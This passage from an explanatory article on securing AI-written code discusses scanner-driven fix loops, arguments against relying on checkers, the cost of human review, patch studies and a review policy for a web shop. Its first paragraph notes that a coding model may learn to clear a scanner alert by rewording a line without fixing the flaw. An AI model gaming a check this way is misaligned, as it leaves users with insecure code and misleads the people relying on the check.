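A loop like this ends when the scanner has no more alerts, even if the code is still insecure. Semgrep would probably flag the text query in the order search. It would be much less likely to detect that Home Assistant's error log should require a login, because nothing in the code marks the log as private. The coder may also learn to clear an alert by rewriting the line so that it no longer matches the scanner's pattern, without fixing the flaw.

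Livshits argues more broadly against relying on checkers, especially those that use language models. Serious vulnerabilities often lie in parts of a program that rarely run, and a checker with a limited budget won't reach them all. An attacker needs to find only one vulnerability and may have a better model or more time. Attackers using next year's models may also find flaws in code that passes today's checks. Livshits would prefer to enforce security rules while the model is generating code, for instance by making it impossible to write an array access without a bounds check.

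That argument shows that no checker can guarantee secure code, but it isn't a reason to skip checking. The order search contains a common mistake that a scan can find in seconds and that an attacker would look for first.

### Human review

Human reviewers can ask questions that a scanner can't, such as whether a customer should be able to see a given page, but their time is expensive. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) estimates that Fable 5.1 produced each secure solution on Endor Labs' benchmark for about $10, while reviewing the whole run would take about $7,800 of a person's time. The run cost $672 in model fees, which implies about 67 secure solutions and about $116 of review for each. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which benefits if companies find manual review too costly, and the estimate doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewers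 would find.

There is little direct evidence on that question. Sajadi and colleagues compared patches that developers had merged, often after review, with model patches that nobody had reviewed. Review may explain part of the difference between 12 and 135 vulnerabilities, but the study can't separate the effect of review from that of the developers' skill. Each SusVibes task began with a vulnerability that programmers had accepted into a real project, so people miss many vulnerabilities too.

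The vulnerable patches that Sajadi and colleagues studied tended to change more files. Llama's vulnerable patches changed 1.7 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches. Code length and complexity were less reliable signs. Reviewers can use the number of files to help decide which patches to check first, but only for that, because a small patch can easily be dangerous, as the three lines of the order search show.

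The web shop could require a person to read any change that handles customer input, logins, payments or files, and leave the rest to the scanner and the reviewer agent. The coder could attach a note listing every outside input and who may use the new function. A staff member who sees "anyone on the internet" next to the order search would know to ask what happens when someone types something unexpected, and whether an email address alone should let someone see a customer's orders.
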